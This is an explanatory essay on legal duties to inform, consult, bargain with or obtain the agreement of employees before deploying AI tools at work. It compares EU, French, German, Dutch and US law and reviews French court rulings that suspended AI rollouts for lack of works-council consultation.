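# When a duty to consult people over AI deployment becomes an empty ritual

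## Informing, consulting, bargaining and deciding together

A duty to consult requires an organisation to inform people about a planned decision and let them respond before it acts, but the organisation still makes the final decision. Employment is one of the older areas where such duties apply. German employee representatives first gained rights to information and consultation in 1920, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Laws, contracts and company policies now also require organisations to consult the people an AI system will affect before using it.

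An organisation can formally comply with a duty to consult by holding a meeting and keeping minutes, then carry on with a plan it settled months earlier. Labour law has dealt with this problem over decades, partly by specifying what a proper consultation involves and partly by giving employees stronger rights than consultation. Depending on the country and the subject, an employer may have to inform its staff, consult them, bargain with them, or win their agreement.

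An invented case makes these four grades easier to compare. An insurer with 300 employees wants an AI tool for the staff who write to customers about their claims. The tool drafts letters and gives every letter an employee sends a score out of 100, which managers can see. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, not the firm that built it. The insurer's duties to its staff depend on the country and, often, on whether the drafting or the scoring is at issue.

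### Informing

The weakest duty is to tell people about a deployment in advance. Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act is an example. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers in Germany, describes it as a duty to inform employee representatives before a high-risk AI system goes into use at the workplace. The Act's "high-risk" category covers systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, including software that evaluates employees' performance. The insurer would therefore have to give notice of the scoring, though probably not of a tool that only drafted letters. It would not have to ask for anyone's views or respond to any it received.

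The insurer has some time before this duty applies. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act leaves national duties to inform or consult workers unchanged, so any stronger ones still apply.

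### Consulting

Consultation lets employees reply to the information they receive. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) sets the common European minimum, in a framework that each member state had to write into its own law. It covers either firms with at least 50 employees or individual workplaces with at least 20, as the member state chooses. The directive defines information as data that the employer gives employee representatives so that they can study a matter, and consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue between the representatives and the employer. When a decision is likely to change the organisation of work substantially, the representatives can give an opinion, meet the employer, and obtain a response with reasons. The two sides must also talk "with a view to reaching an agreement". If they do not reach one, the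 directive provides no further procedure, so the employer decides.

In France, the *comité social et économique* (CSE) represents employees in this exchange. It is a works council, a body that a firm's employees elect and that has legal rights against the employer. A 2017 ordinance created it by merging three older bodies, as the regional labour office DREETS PACA explains. *Article L2312-8 of the French Labour Code*, in French Business Law's English translation, requires the employer to inform and consult the council about the introduction of new technologies, among other matters. The council responds with an opinion, which the employer may reject.

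But it may not start early. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports a case close to the insurer's. A specialist media company had put an in-house assistant on its intranet that transcribed recordings, corrected and rephrased texts and suggested headlines, without consulting its CSE. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the company to suspend its AI tools until it had done so. The judges did not accept that the technology was no longer new because other firms already used it, or that some employees' private use of AI tools made consultation unnecessary.

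Merely informing the council would not have satisfied French law either. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes a company that told its CSE about new AI applications in January 2024, after which the council asked several times for a consultation. The court at Nanterre ruled in February 2025 that a company must consult its CSE before introducing new technology. There is some room to argue that the insurer's drafting function alone did not require consultation, since CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* maintains that the duty arises only where a technology has foreseeable effects on work or workers.

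Article L2312-38 of the French Labour Code (French Business Law) requires the employer to inform and consult the CSE before deciding on any means of monitoring employees' activity, but only to inform it about "automated personnel management processes". The insurer therefore has an obvious motive to describe its scoring as a personnel management process. The broader article on new technologies would probably defeat this manoeuvre, but the motive shows how much can depend on whether an employer must consult or only inform.

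### Bargaining

American law instead works through unions. Under the *National Labor Relations Act* (1935), employees in a suitable group of jobs, known as a bargaining unit, can choose a union by majority. Section 9(a) makes that union the exclusive representative of everybody in the unit, including those who voted against it. Section 8(a)(5) makes it an unfair labour practice for the employer to refuse to bargain with the union. Section 8(d) requires both sides to meet at reasonable times, confer in good faith about wages, hours and other conditions of employment, and sign a written contract if they reach agreement and either side asks for one. The obligation "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal", or to make a concession.

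Employees without a union have none of this. The Act does not cover government employees, farm labourers, independent contractors or supervisors. An American employer cannot easily fill the gap with its own council, because section 8(a)(2) forbids employers to dominate or finance a labour organisation, which the Act defines to include employee committees that deal with the employer over working conditions.

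The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces these rules in the private sector. The Act provides for five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent for five-year terms, and the Board needs three for a quorum. A separate General Counsel investigates charges and decides which become formal complaints. A union that believes an employer has refused to bargain has six months to file a charge.

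The NLRB's guidance for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, explains more clearly what the duty involves day to day. An employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, known as mandatory subjects, if the union asks. It may not change them before reaching agreement or impasse (a genuine deadlock), except in a few circumstances such as an economic emergency. After a valid impasse, it may put into effect terms it had already offered. Hard bargaining is lawful, but surface bargaining, in which a party goes through the motions with no intention of reaching agreement, is not.

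If the insurer were American and its claims staff had a union, the scoring would very likely count as a working condition, most clearly if scores affected pay or discipline. The insurer might argue that buying the tool was a decision about the direction of the business, which it could make alone. Even if it won that argument, it would still have to negotiate over the consequences of the decision (known as effects bargaining), such as workloads, training and lost jobs.

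An employer that waits for a real impasse makes the final decision here too, as it does after a French consultation, and the directive's aim of reaching agreement narrows the difference further. The union has its advantage before then, while the two sides negotiate. During that time working conditions stay as they are, the union can demand relevant information, and its members can usually strike. If the talks succeed, the employer cannot change the resulting contract during its term without the union's consent.

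### Deciding together

Under co-determination, the employer may not act on a matter without the works council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it. Germany is the leading example. Hogan Lovells dates these rights to the Works Constitution Act of 1972, which added them to the older rights to information and consultation. According to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, employees can elect a works council in any private firm with at least five adult staff, three of whom have been there for more than six months. The election is optional, and without a works council nobody holds these rights.

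The German statute, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, treats the drafting and scoring done by the insurer's tool differently. The drafting would fall under section 90, which covers working procedures "including the use of artificial intelligence" and obliges the employer to inform the council of its plans and consult it early enough for suggestions and objections to influence them. The scoring falls under section 87, because it involves a technical device for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and under section 94, because the scores rest on general criteria for assessing staff. Both sections require the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*) makes a binding decision, so neither can decide alone.

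Even the drafting might need some agreement, for instance on when staff must use the tool, because such rules count as rules of conduct. Covington's checklist contains fourteen entitlements that an AI project may trigger, from a right to see documents to a right to negotiate compensation for a major reorganisation. German employers complain of delay, and the government has responded. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) describes a plan, announced on 2 July 2026, to make software and AI easier to introduce. Employers' associations and unions were to work out proposals first, and no bill existed when Orrick wrote.

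The Dutch Works Councils Act makes a similar distinction. Firms with 50 or more employees must set up a council, which has a right to advise on important decisions, including major investments in new technology. An employer that rejects the advice must normally wait a month, during which the council can challenge the decision in court. The employer needs the council's consent, or a judge's permission instead, for rules on appraising staff and for systems that can monitor them. A Dutch insurer would probably have to seek the council's advice about the drafting and its consent for the scoring.

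### When consultation is an empty ritual

Concern about token participation long predates AI. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) wrote about American programmes for urban renewal, poverty relief and run-down city neighbourhoods, in which officials were supposed to involve poor residents. She had advised on one of them, Model Cities. Arnstein contrasted "the empty ritual of participation" with real power over the outcome, and ranked eight forms of participation as rungs of a ladder. She did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. The next three were informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because people could speak but officials remained free to ignore them. The top three were partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

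An insurer that only informs or consults its staff would be on one of the token rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Bargaining and co-determination come closer to partnership, which she described in terms of negotiation and trade-offs. But the rung does not settle whether a particular consultation was empty, as two of her examples of consultation show. In New Haven, officials held a large public meeting on a grant proposal that residents had played no part in writing, and asked for a show of hands on each item, such as a health clinic. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Planners and residents agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions instead. In Arnstein's account, the Denver residents had no veto either, but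 their planners' programme could still change.

A consultation is an empty ritual when the decision-maker performs the steps but no response could have altered the decision. Nobody can directly observe what a different response would have done, so a judge or researcher has to infer it. A contract that the decision-maker signed before the first meeting, with no way out, would be strong evidence of a ritual, as would a written reply dated before the opinion it answers. Costed alternatives, or a pilot that the decision-maker could still cancel, would be evidence against it.

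The outcome alone is weak evidence of whether a consultation was real. Suppose the council objects that the scores will penalise employees who handle complicated claims. The insurer checks three months of letters, finds no such pattern, explains this to the council and goes ahead. The consultation was real even though the council lost, because a different finding could have changed the plan. A firm can also put a feature into its proposal just so that it can give it up later, and that concession doesn't show that the consultation was real.

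A German dispute shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell real consultation from an empty ritual. A paper in the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes works councils that drew up detailed plans for a cheaper production line and the survival of their site, and says management could simply ignore them. The paper is a political text arguing for wider co-determination, and the law requires more of employers than this suggests. Under section 92a of the Works Constitution Act, an employer must discuss a council's proposals for protecting jobs and give reasons for rejecting them, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees. But a manager can write reasons for rejecting a plan without having considered it.

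Under this definition, a consultation can be empty even when the employer's decision is good. If the insurer has already thought of every argument its staff could raise, nothing they say will change its mind. This may seem to condemn an employer for being right, but the definition applies only to the procedure. In practice, few decisions are completely closed. The insurer may be set on buying the tool but undecided about who sees the scores, how long it keeps them, and whether an employee can contest one. It makes sense to apply the test to each of these questions separately. An employer who says at the outset which ones are closed is at least not pretending to consult on them.

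### The five working parts

A consultation duty has five parts, and a failure in any of them can be enough to empty it.

- The trigger is whatever brings the duty into play. It fails if it comes after the insurer has signed the contract, or if the scoring arrives unnoticed in a routine software update.
- Disclosure is the information that the insurer hands over. It fails when employees get the vendor's brochure and nothing on how the tool calculates a score or what managers will do with it.
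- The exchange is the discussion itself, and it fails when the manager across the table has no authority to change anything.
- Deadlock is the point at which the two sides cannot agree. The rule for it fails if the insurer need only sit out a short deadline and then proceed as planned.
- The remedy is what a court or agency can do about a breach. It fails when it costs the insurer less than a proper consultation would have, or comes so late that the department can no longer work without the tool.

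## Which AI deployments trigger the duty, and how early

A works council can change an AI tool far more easily before the employer commits to it. Suppose the insurer approves a budget for AI in its claims department in January, lets twenty volunteers try two products in March, signs a three-year contract in June and trains everybody else in September. In January the council could argue against scoring altogether, and in March it could press for the product that does the least scoring. After June, any change means going back to the vendor and probably paying. After September, it also means retraining 300 people and taking the scores away from managers who now rely on them. By then the talks are likely to cover only minor matters, such as the wording of the user guide.

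Vendor deadlines can leave employers little room to act on objections. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, moved staff to a new version of a chatbot in March 2025. When its works council went to court, the company replied that it could not suspend the new version because the vendor had stopped maintaining the old one at the end of February. At CS Group, a French software company, managers presented two new programs to the council on 17 September 2025, about seven weeks before the licence for the old program ran out, which left little time for objections. Neither company necessarily planned the timing this way.

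### When a decision is settled

French courts try to make the duty arise before that point. Sandra Mitterrand, the judge in the France Télévisions case, set out the rule in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé* (2025). A company must consult its CSE before a governing body expresses an intention that binds the company and is settled enough to affect its organisation, management or general running. The plan need not be detailed, and the duty has already arisen if later talks about the details could not reopen the decision in principle. Mitterrand based this on rulings dating back to 1997 by the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes. She also cited a 1996 ruling on complex projects, which requires an employer that takes its decisions in stages to consult before each one.

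The first rule stops an employer from waiting until it has a finished plan, and the second stops it from consulting once on a two-page AI strategy that nobody would bother to oppose, then treating everything it buys afterwards as covered. If the insurer's directors resolve in January that claims staff will get individual scores by the autumn, they have settled the principle and must consult, even though nobody has chosen a product. If they only set aside money to look at products, they probably don't need to consult yet. A later decision to use the scores in annual appraisals would need its own consultation.

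The Court of Cassation ruled on 27 November 2024 (no. 23-13.806) that when an employer has skipped this step, the judge should order it to convene the council within a set time and give it the required information, with a financial penalty for delay. Where appropriate, the judge should also suspend the measure until the consultation is complete. The court regarded this as an appropriate remedy under the 2002 European directive.

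All the French AI rulings came after that decision, and nearly all are orders by a single judge in urgent proceedings (*référé*). This judge can act quickly against an obvious breach of the law but does not finally decide the dispute. A council that loses has therefore failed to show an obvious breach, but this does not establish that the employer was in the right. The penalty for disobeying an order is an *astreinte*, a sum the company owes for each day or each instance.

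### The French AI rulings

The first ruling in the series, issued in Nanterre on 14 February 2025, concerned the insurer MetLife. According to CMS, MetLife thought it only had to inform its CSE about its new AI tools, and the council sued on 17 June 2024. MetLife called its use of the tools a pilot, but the judge found that employees were already working with them, treated the pilot as the first stage of the rollout, and suspended it until the consultation was over.

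Infopro Digital owns two trade-press companies, Gisi (*L'Usine nouvelle*, *LSA*) and Groupe Moniteur (*Le Moniteur*, *La Gazette des communes*). According to the staff representatives, in SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, managers had run working groups on generative AI for more than a year without involving the councils, and had encouraged journalists and sales staff to use the tools without training. When the councils asked for a consultation, managers replied that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work.

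On 15 July 2025 the court at Créteil ruled for both councils. The judge considered it beyond serious dispute that AI was a new technology and that its deployment in the press could affect journalists' working conditions. The effect on working conditions was easy to infer, since the tools polished style, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes that no judge had previously expressly classed an AI tool as a "new technology" under Article L2312-8 of the Labour Code. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation closed, with a penalty of 1,000 euros a day, and awarded each council 5,000 euros in damages. The working groups could continue, which was sensible because a working group can study a tool without settling whether anyone has to use it.

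According to the union SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), after the order managers switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, and not until the end of August. The consultation ran from late September to the start of December. Both councils gave unfavourable opinions on the tools, which the newsrooms had already been using for months. Managers turned down the councils' requests for an AI charter and for regular consultation during the rollout, promised a training plan, and switched the two tools back on. This is one party's version, but if it is roughly right, the order led to a consultation and very little else.

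The France Télévisions decision of 2 September 2025 is the most useful of the set because the same judge reached opposite results on two tools. MedIAGen was a secure platform through which employees could use commercial AI models and build their own assistants for particular tasks. About 800 people had used it since the spring of 2024, and the company planned to open it to everyone. Raiponse, a chatbot that answered employees' questions about personnel matters, had existed since November 2022, and 1,500 employees had the new version.

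The company argued that MedIAGen changed nothing because staff were already visiting AI websites from their work computers, the platform only made this safer, and nobody had to use it. Mitterrand rejected all three points. She found that MedIAGen was the company's first introduction of generative AI, whatever individuals had done on their own, because the company had never consulted the council about the technology. She also cited the company's own presentations, in which it promised operational efficiency and described assistants that would automate daily tasks. The company had made training a condition of access, which she thought would spread the technology further and deepen its effects, though she accepted that nobody yet knew exactly what those effects would be.

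In Raiponse, by contrast, the company did not have to consult the council again. It had replaced the chatbot's language technology with a large language model, which was a big technical change, but the council had already given an opinion on the first version in June 2022. The new version covered more topics and drew on more documents, but the council had not shown, or even precisely alleged, any new function likely to affect employees. To the worry that wrong answers might lead people to give up rights they had, Mitterrand replied that the risk was not new, since the old version had answered correctly only about 85 per cent of the time.

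The judge ordered the company to begin consulting on MedIAGen within 15 days and to suspend its deployment meanwhile. Each order carried a penalty of 1,500 euros a day for up to six months, a maximum of about 270,000 euros. She considered the platform's 800 existing users a reason to suspend it, because the final decision could still benefit from the council's opinion. She refused the council damages because the company had at least informed it, and whether the company also had to consult it was open to serious argument.

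The CS Group case concerned replacement software. Two of the company's business units had used Whoz, a program in which employees listed their skills and generated CVs. When the licence ended, managers planned to replace it with two others, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. They told the council, which asked for a consultation the same day. The company refused, but it held back the rollout while the case was pending. It argued that Whoz already contained AI and that the new programs did much the same things.

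In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé* (2026), dated 29 January, Judge Virginie Polo largely agreed with the company about the technology, finding that Whoz already used AI and that the new functions did not go substantially beyond the old ones, though her evidence on Cornerstone came only from the other vendor. She still ordered the company to open a consultation and suspend the rollout, with a penalty on each order of 500 euros a day for up to 90 days, or up to 90,000 euros in all. The minutes of the September meeting showed that the programs would reach every employee, nearly 2,000 people in France, whereas Whoz had reached two units. Managers had called adoption "inevitable". They had also confirmed that Whoz played no part in individual reviews, but they intended to use the data in annual reviews, project assignments and training decisions.

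Less than two weeks later, on 10 February 2026, a works council (CSE) lost a case over its company's four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 with volunteers. The council had tried to force a consultation by appointing an expert. The Paris court sided with the employer for two reasons, CMS reports. The company was still experimenting, with volunteers and a fixed end date, and had not yet decided on a real deployment. The trial also had very little effect on working conditions, because it was not aimed at particular tasks or jobs and did not change how work was organised. The council had argued that the tool might intensify work and eliminate some posts, but the judge considered this hypothetical. The judge added that a rise in productivity does not in itself endanger anyone's health.

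On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on the in-house assistant at a specialist media company. This is almost certainly the Infopro appeal, although Flichy Grangé does not name the company. Both cases involve trade journalists who used ChatGPT alongside another AI tool, the case number dates from 2025, and Créteil lies within the Paris court's territory. If the match is right, the suspension had little practical effect, because by the staff side's account the consultation had ended and the tools had been running again since December. The ruling matters more as a precedent, because it comes from an appeal court. In 2024, a Hamburg court reached a different result under German co-determination law in a case where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts.

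### From consultation to redundancies

The Infopro dispute led to a further ruling. On 4 May 2026 managers announced that they would cut all 19 permanent sub-editors' posts at the two companies and create five new posts for editors who would work with AI across 26 titles. After months of denying that AI was a new technology, they justified the cuts by "technological change", as the staff representatives point out in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026).

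In Bouvines's *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (2026), a union delegate says the company opened the redundancy procedure before demonstrating the tool to staff. In the demonstration, the delegate saw it correct spelling, flag facts for checking without checking them, and lengthen an article it rewrote. The company was still testing the tool when it began consulting on the redundancies. According to SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026), the regional labour authority strongly urged the company in July to extend the consultation by at least a month because the councils' experts still lacked documents.

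On 15 September 2026 the Créteil court suspended the reorganisation at Gisi and the eight redundancies planned there (Boursorama, *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, 2026). The ruling was not about what triggers consultation. The council argued that the plan endangered employees' health (Paquette, *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*, 2026). The company had admitted that people would have to check the AI's work, but nobody had measured how much work that would be or simulated the new arrangement. The judge told the company to test the tool under real conditions and produce trial issues, to establish which of the sub-editors' tasks it could take over. The penalty is 8,000 euros a day over three months, far above those in the earlier cases.

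On 30 September 2026 a union at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, filed a formal alert over what it considers a failure to consult on AI, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026). The company then had five working days to meet the union.

The table sets the rulings side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Tool | Stage of use | Staff | Result | Suspension | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
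| MetLife, 14 Feb 2025 | Set of AI applications | "Pilot" already in use | – | Must consult | Yes | – |
| Infopro, 15 July 2025 | ChatGPT, writing and transcription tools | In use | Staff of two publishers | Must consult | Tools yes, working groups no | €1,000 a day |
| France Télévisions, 2 Sept 2025 | MedIAGen, AI platform | In use since spring 2024 | 800, then everybody | Must consult | Yes | €1,500 a day, up to 6 months, on each of two orders |
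| France Télévisions, 2 Sept 2025 | Raiponse, new version of a chatbot | In use since March 2025 | 1,500 | No duty | No | None |
| CS Group, 29 Jan 2026 | Skills and CV software | Rollout held back by the company | Nearly 2,000 | Must consult | Yes | €500 a day, up to 90 days, on each of two orders |
| Copilot 365, 10 Feb 2026 | General assistant | Four-month trial | Volunteers | No duty | No | None |
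| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house assistant | In use | Newsroom staff | Must consult | Yes | – |
| Gisi, 15 Sept 2026 | AI to replace sub-editors | Tests unfinished | 8 posts | Must test under real conditions | Reorganisation and redundancies | €8,000 a day, over 3 months |

### Effects on work, not technical novelty

Raiponse and CS Group are consistent if the test is how the tool changes people's work, though they look contradictory if the test is whether the technology is new. The Raiponse chatbot used a new kind of model, but employees asked it the same sort of question as before, and it needed no consultation. CS Group's skills software did roughly what its predecessor had done and did need one, because data that had once helped two units write CVs would now feed into every employee's annual review. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* reads the orders this way too,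 and complains that the duty to consult on "new technologies" apparently no longer requires a new technology.

The insurer would therefore probably not trigger the duty by buying a better drafting model from the same vendor, but it probably would by switching on a previously unused scoring feature in its old software, even without installing anything.

The test also affects which documents matter. In both cases the judge relied on what the employer had told its own staff. An employer that has promised staff large efficiency gains will find it hard to argue in court that the tool doesn't affect their work. This gives employers a perverse incentive to be vague when they present a new tool, though vagueness also makes it harder to persuade staff to accept it.

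The biggest remaining disagreement is over how certain the effects have to be. Mitterrand ordered a consultation on MedIAGen while conceding that its impact was not precisely known. Five months later, a judge of the same Paris court dismissed the predicted effects of Copilot as hypothetical. Both tools were general assistants that staff were free to ignore. Mitterrand gave no weight to the fact that use was voluntary, while the Copilot judge counted it in the employer's favour.

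The length and scale of use explain part of the gap, since MedIAGen had run for over a year and was about to reach everyone. The legal ground explains more, because the Copilot council relied on the wording about an "important" change to working conditions rather than the wording about new technologies. Mitterrand noted that until the end of 2017 the Labour Code required consultation on "important" technology projects likely to affect jobs, skills, pay, training or working conditions, while the present text mentions only the introduction of new technologies. She concluded that a project no longer has to be important, and that it is enough if it may affect employees' situation.

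CMS disagrees, arguing that the Copilot council would have lost on either ground because the duty still presupposes foreseeable effects on work. In an earlier commentary, it supported a similar condition with a ministry circular from 1984, which is weak support because parliament has since rewritten the statute. The firm does have a point about the purpose of the duty, since a council can say little about a tool that affects nobody. But a council cannot always identify the effects in advance, and consultation is partly meant to uncover them. If the council had to prove them first, it would need the information it was requesting.

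A second argument concerns the environment. The same article of the Labour Code requires employers to consult on the environmental consequences of the measures it lists. *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA* (Despax, 2026) recommends that councils use this requirement to argue for consultation when managers call AI a mere tool, an experiment or a technical update. This may help a council's case, but it probably does not bring more AI projects under the duty. The requirement applies only to measures the article already covers, so a council would still have to show that the AI project is one of them.

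### Pilots, and the objection that consultation comes too early

Employers' lawyers dislike the trend, and the subtitle of CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* refers to the "forcing" of consultation. Their best argument concerns trials. A company that has not yet tried a tool can't say how it will affect workloads. If the company has to consult first, the council will ask questions that nobody can answer, and the company may drop a harmless experiment because the paperwork costs more than the experiment. CMS argues that consultation has no purpose during a time-limited pilot when the company has not decided whether to deploy the tool. It adds that the Court of Cassation has long treated temporary measures as too minor to count as important changes to working conditions.

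This is a good argument about real trials. A council that insists on a full consultation before twenty volunteers may test a drafting assistant for a month loses goodwill and has less evidence for its opinion than if it had waited for the results. The Gisi ruling also supports trials, since the judge ordered the employer to run one.

But an employer can easily call a tool a "pilot" with no intention of withdrawing it. MetLife's staff were already working with the applications that the company called a pilot. MedIAGen began with 800 users, and a year later the employer was planning to give it to everyone, with no consultation in between. In a long trial, staff build their routines around the tool and managers put the expected savings into next year's budget, so the employer has in effect decided to keep the tool before it formally does so. CMS concedes that a council may legitimately demand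 to be consulted when a trial drags on and threatens to present it with a fait accompli, and cites the MetLife order.

A judge therefore has to decide whether the employer could still abandon the tool. A fixed end date and the use of volunteers suggest that it could, and the Copilot trial had both. It also helps if the old way of working still exists and if nobody uses the trial data to assess staff. These signs prove little if the company has already signed a three-year contract. By these criteria, the insurer's March trial would pass if the insurer shared the volunteers' experience with the council and consulted it before signing in June. CMS itself advises employers to inform the council before a test begins, partly because an informed council is less inclined to demand a consultation during the trial. It also mentions collective agreements that already provide for this.

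Consultation slows companies down, but in the litigated cases refusing to consult took longer. MetLife told its council about the tools in January 2024 and was still in court thirteen months later. CS Group held back its rollout for more than four months because it would not open a consultation. Infopro's consultation, with two councils and outside experts, took about ten weeks once it started. This comparison is biased because the law reports leave out companies that skipped consultation on a small tool and heard no complaint. Those companies avoided the delay, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

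### The American trigger

Under American law, the duty arises for new technology as it does for any other change, when an employer with a unionised workforce plans a material change to a mandatory subject of bargaining. The insurer's scoring would very likely qualify. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer had to bargain over hidden surveillance cameras in the workplace, and a program that rates every letter an employee writes affects daily working conditions at least as directly. An AI tool that replaces the work itself is a harder case.

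Two US Supreme Court decisions bear on which AI deployments trigger the duty. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a California manufacturer told its maintenance workers' union, a few days before their contract expired, that it would give the work to an outside contractor and that talks on a new contract would be pointless. The Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision. The contractor's employees would do the same work in the same plant, and the company was neither investing new capital nor changing its basic business. It wanted to cut labour costs, which a union can offer to help reduce.

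*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) reached the opposite result. A cleaning company gave up its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed its workers there, about 35 people. The Court held that the company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. Under the Court's balancing test, an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations and collective bargaining outweighs the burden on the business. The company still had to bargain over the effects, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

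Neither decision settles the question for AI. Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in *Fibreboard* listed investment in labour-saving machinery among the decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", and employers will quote it, but he was writing for three justices, not for the Court. In *First National Maintenance*, the majority expressly left automation to be judged on the facts of each case.

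If the American insurer uses the drafting tool to cut 40 of its claims staff, the union would argue from *Fibreboard* that the firm is in the same business and has merely replaced those staff with a cheaper way to write the same letters to the same customers. The insurer would reply that it is changing how it operates and investing in technology, which is for management to decide. The union has the stronger case if the tool is a monthly subscription, because the insurer has committed little capital and can cancel, but the weaker case if the insurer rebuilds its whole claims system around AI. Sending the letters to an outside company whose smaller staff used AI would be very close to the facts of *Fibreboard*.

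If the insurer wins, the union is left with only effects bargaining, over matters such as severance pay and the order of layoffs. This is a real right, but it starts after the decision is settled, which is what the French rule tries to prevent. The timing rules help a little. The employer must give notice early enough for talks to matter, and a union that gets such notice must promptly ask to bargain or lose the right. The union keeps the right if the notice merely announced a final decision. In *Ciba-Geigy* (1982) the Board refused to fault a union for failing to request talks that the employer had already made pointless.

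### Signing the trigger away

A union can also give up its right to bargain over a subject through its contract, often without having thought about AI. Most American collective agreements contain a management-rights clause, which lists what the employer may do alone. Suppose the insurer's contract, signed in 2021, allows it to "introduce new or improved methods and equipment". Whether this covers scoring employees depends on how strictly the Board reads such clauses, and its approach has changed.

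In *MV Transportation* (2019), the Board adopted the "contract coverage" test, which lets an employer make a change without bargaining if a contract clause, read in the ordinary way, covers it. The insurer would have a good chance under this test because the scoring tool is arguably a new method. On 10 December 2024, in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, where the employer had put cameras in its trucks without bargaining, the Board returned to the older and stricter test. Under that test, a union loses its right to bargain only by a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. The insurer would probably lose, because a clause about methods and equipment does not mention monitoring or rating staff, and nobody could show that the union had knowingly given up its right to bargain over them.

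The stricter test may not last. The Board had no quorum for almost all of 2025 and regained one around the turn of the year with two Republican members. By custom it overturns a precedent only with three votes, so *Endurance* was still in place as 2026 began. A third Republican vote would be enough to bring back the 2019 test, so a union relying on *Endurance* should check that it still holds. Even if it does, it may not help in every court, because an employer that loses before the Board can always appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which has applied the contract coverage test since the 1990s.

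Unions can negotiate their own trigger, which binds the employer even if the Board changes its test. Politico's journalists negotiated a clause that required notice before the company used AI in ways that affected their work, and an arbitrator later enforced it. A clause like this can specify which event starts the notice period, such as a budget request or the first day of a trial, and can state that software updates count.

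## What must be disclosed, and who helps people understand it

A notice clause like Politico's ensures that people are consulted in time, but they can contribute little unless they know what the tool does. Suppose the insurer tells its staff only that the scoring "supports letter quality". They can reply that they dislike being scored, and the insurer can thank them for their views without changing anything. If it also discloses that the tool gives long letters lower scores, the claims handlers can point out that a letter refusing a disputed flood claim has to cover the policy wording, the surveyor's findings and the customer's right to appeal, and so runs to three pages. The insurer then has to adjust the tool, exempt those letters or explain why it will do neither.

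With AI this information is harder to get, often because the employer doesn't have it. The insurer buys its tool from a software company, which may rent the underlying model from a much larger one. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the employer remains responsible for using such a system, while the data, documentation and expertise are spread across several layers of contracts. This limits what the employer, staff representatives and even regulators can inspect. The article is a narrative review, so it doesn't measure how common this problem is.

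The tool can also change after the insurer has bought it. If the vendor switches to a newer model over a weekend, a letter that would have scored 80 on Friday may score 70 on Monday, and what the insurer told its staff in the spring will be out of date. Employees know even less than their employer. As the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam writes in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), they may not even know which data the employer feeds into the system, let alone the reasons for a particular decision.

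### What an American union can ask for

In the United States, a union has to ask for information, and the employer must then supply whatever is relevant to the union's work. The test for relevance is generous and comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Acme Industrial Co* (1967). The case began when a union discovered in January 1964 that machinery was leaving the plant. The contract restricted subcontracting and gave some employees the right to follow equipment to a new site. The union asked how many machines had gone, when, where and why, and whether they were in production elsewhere. The company answered that it owed no explanation because nobody had lost a job or been downgraded in the five days before the request.

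The Court upheld the Board's order to answer. The information only had to be probably relevant and useful to the union, whether or not its complaint turned out to be justified. Otherwise the union might have to pay for an arbitration only to learn that the machines had been scrapped. The five questions adapt easily to software. The insurer's union could ask when the scoring starts, in which teams, how many people it covers, what it is for, and whether anyone else uses the data.

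Information about the working conditions of employees the union represents is automatically considered relevant. For anything else, such as a vendor contract, the union has to explain why the material is relevant. The employer can then refuse only if it shows that the information is irrelevant, does not exist or must stay private for a valid reason.

An employer may also have to back up its own arguments. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co* (1956), a union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company replied that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business, and refused to produce any evidence. Justice Hugo Black wrote that claims made in good-faith bargaining must be honest, and that an argument important enough to make is important enough to need some proof. The Board had asked only for "reasonable proof", and the Court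 declined to require disclosure every time an employer says it cannot afford a raise.

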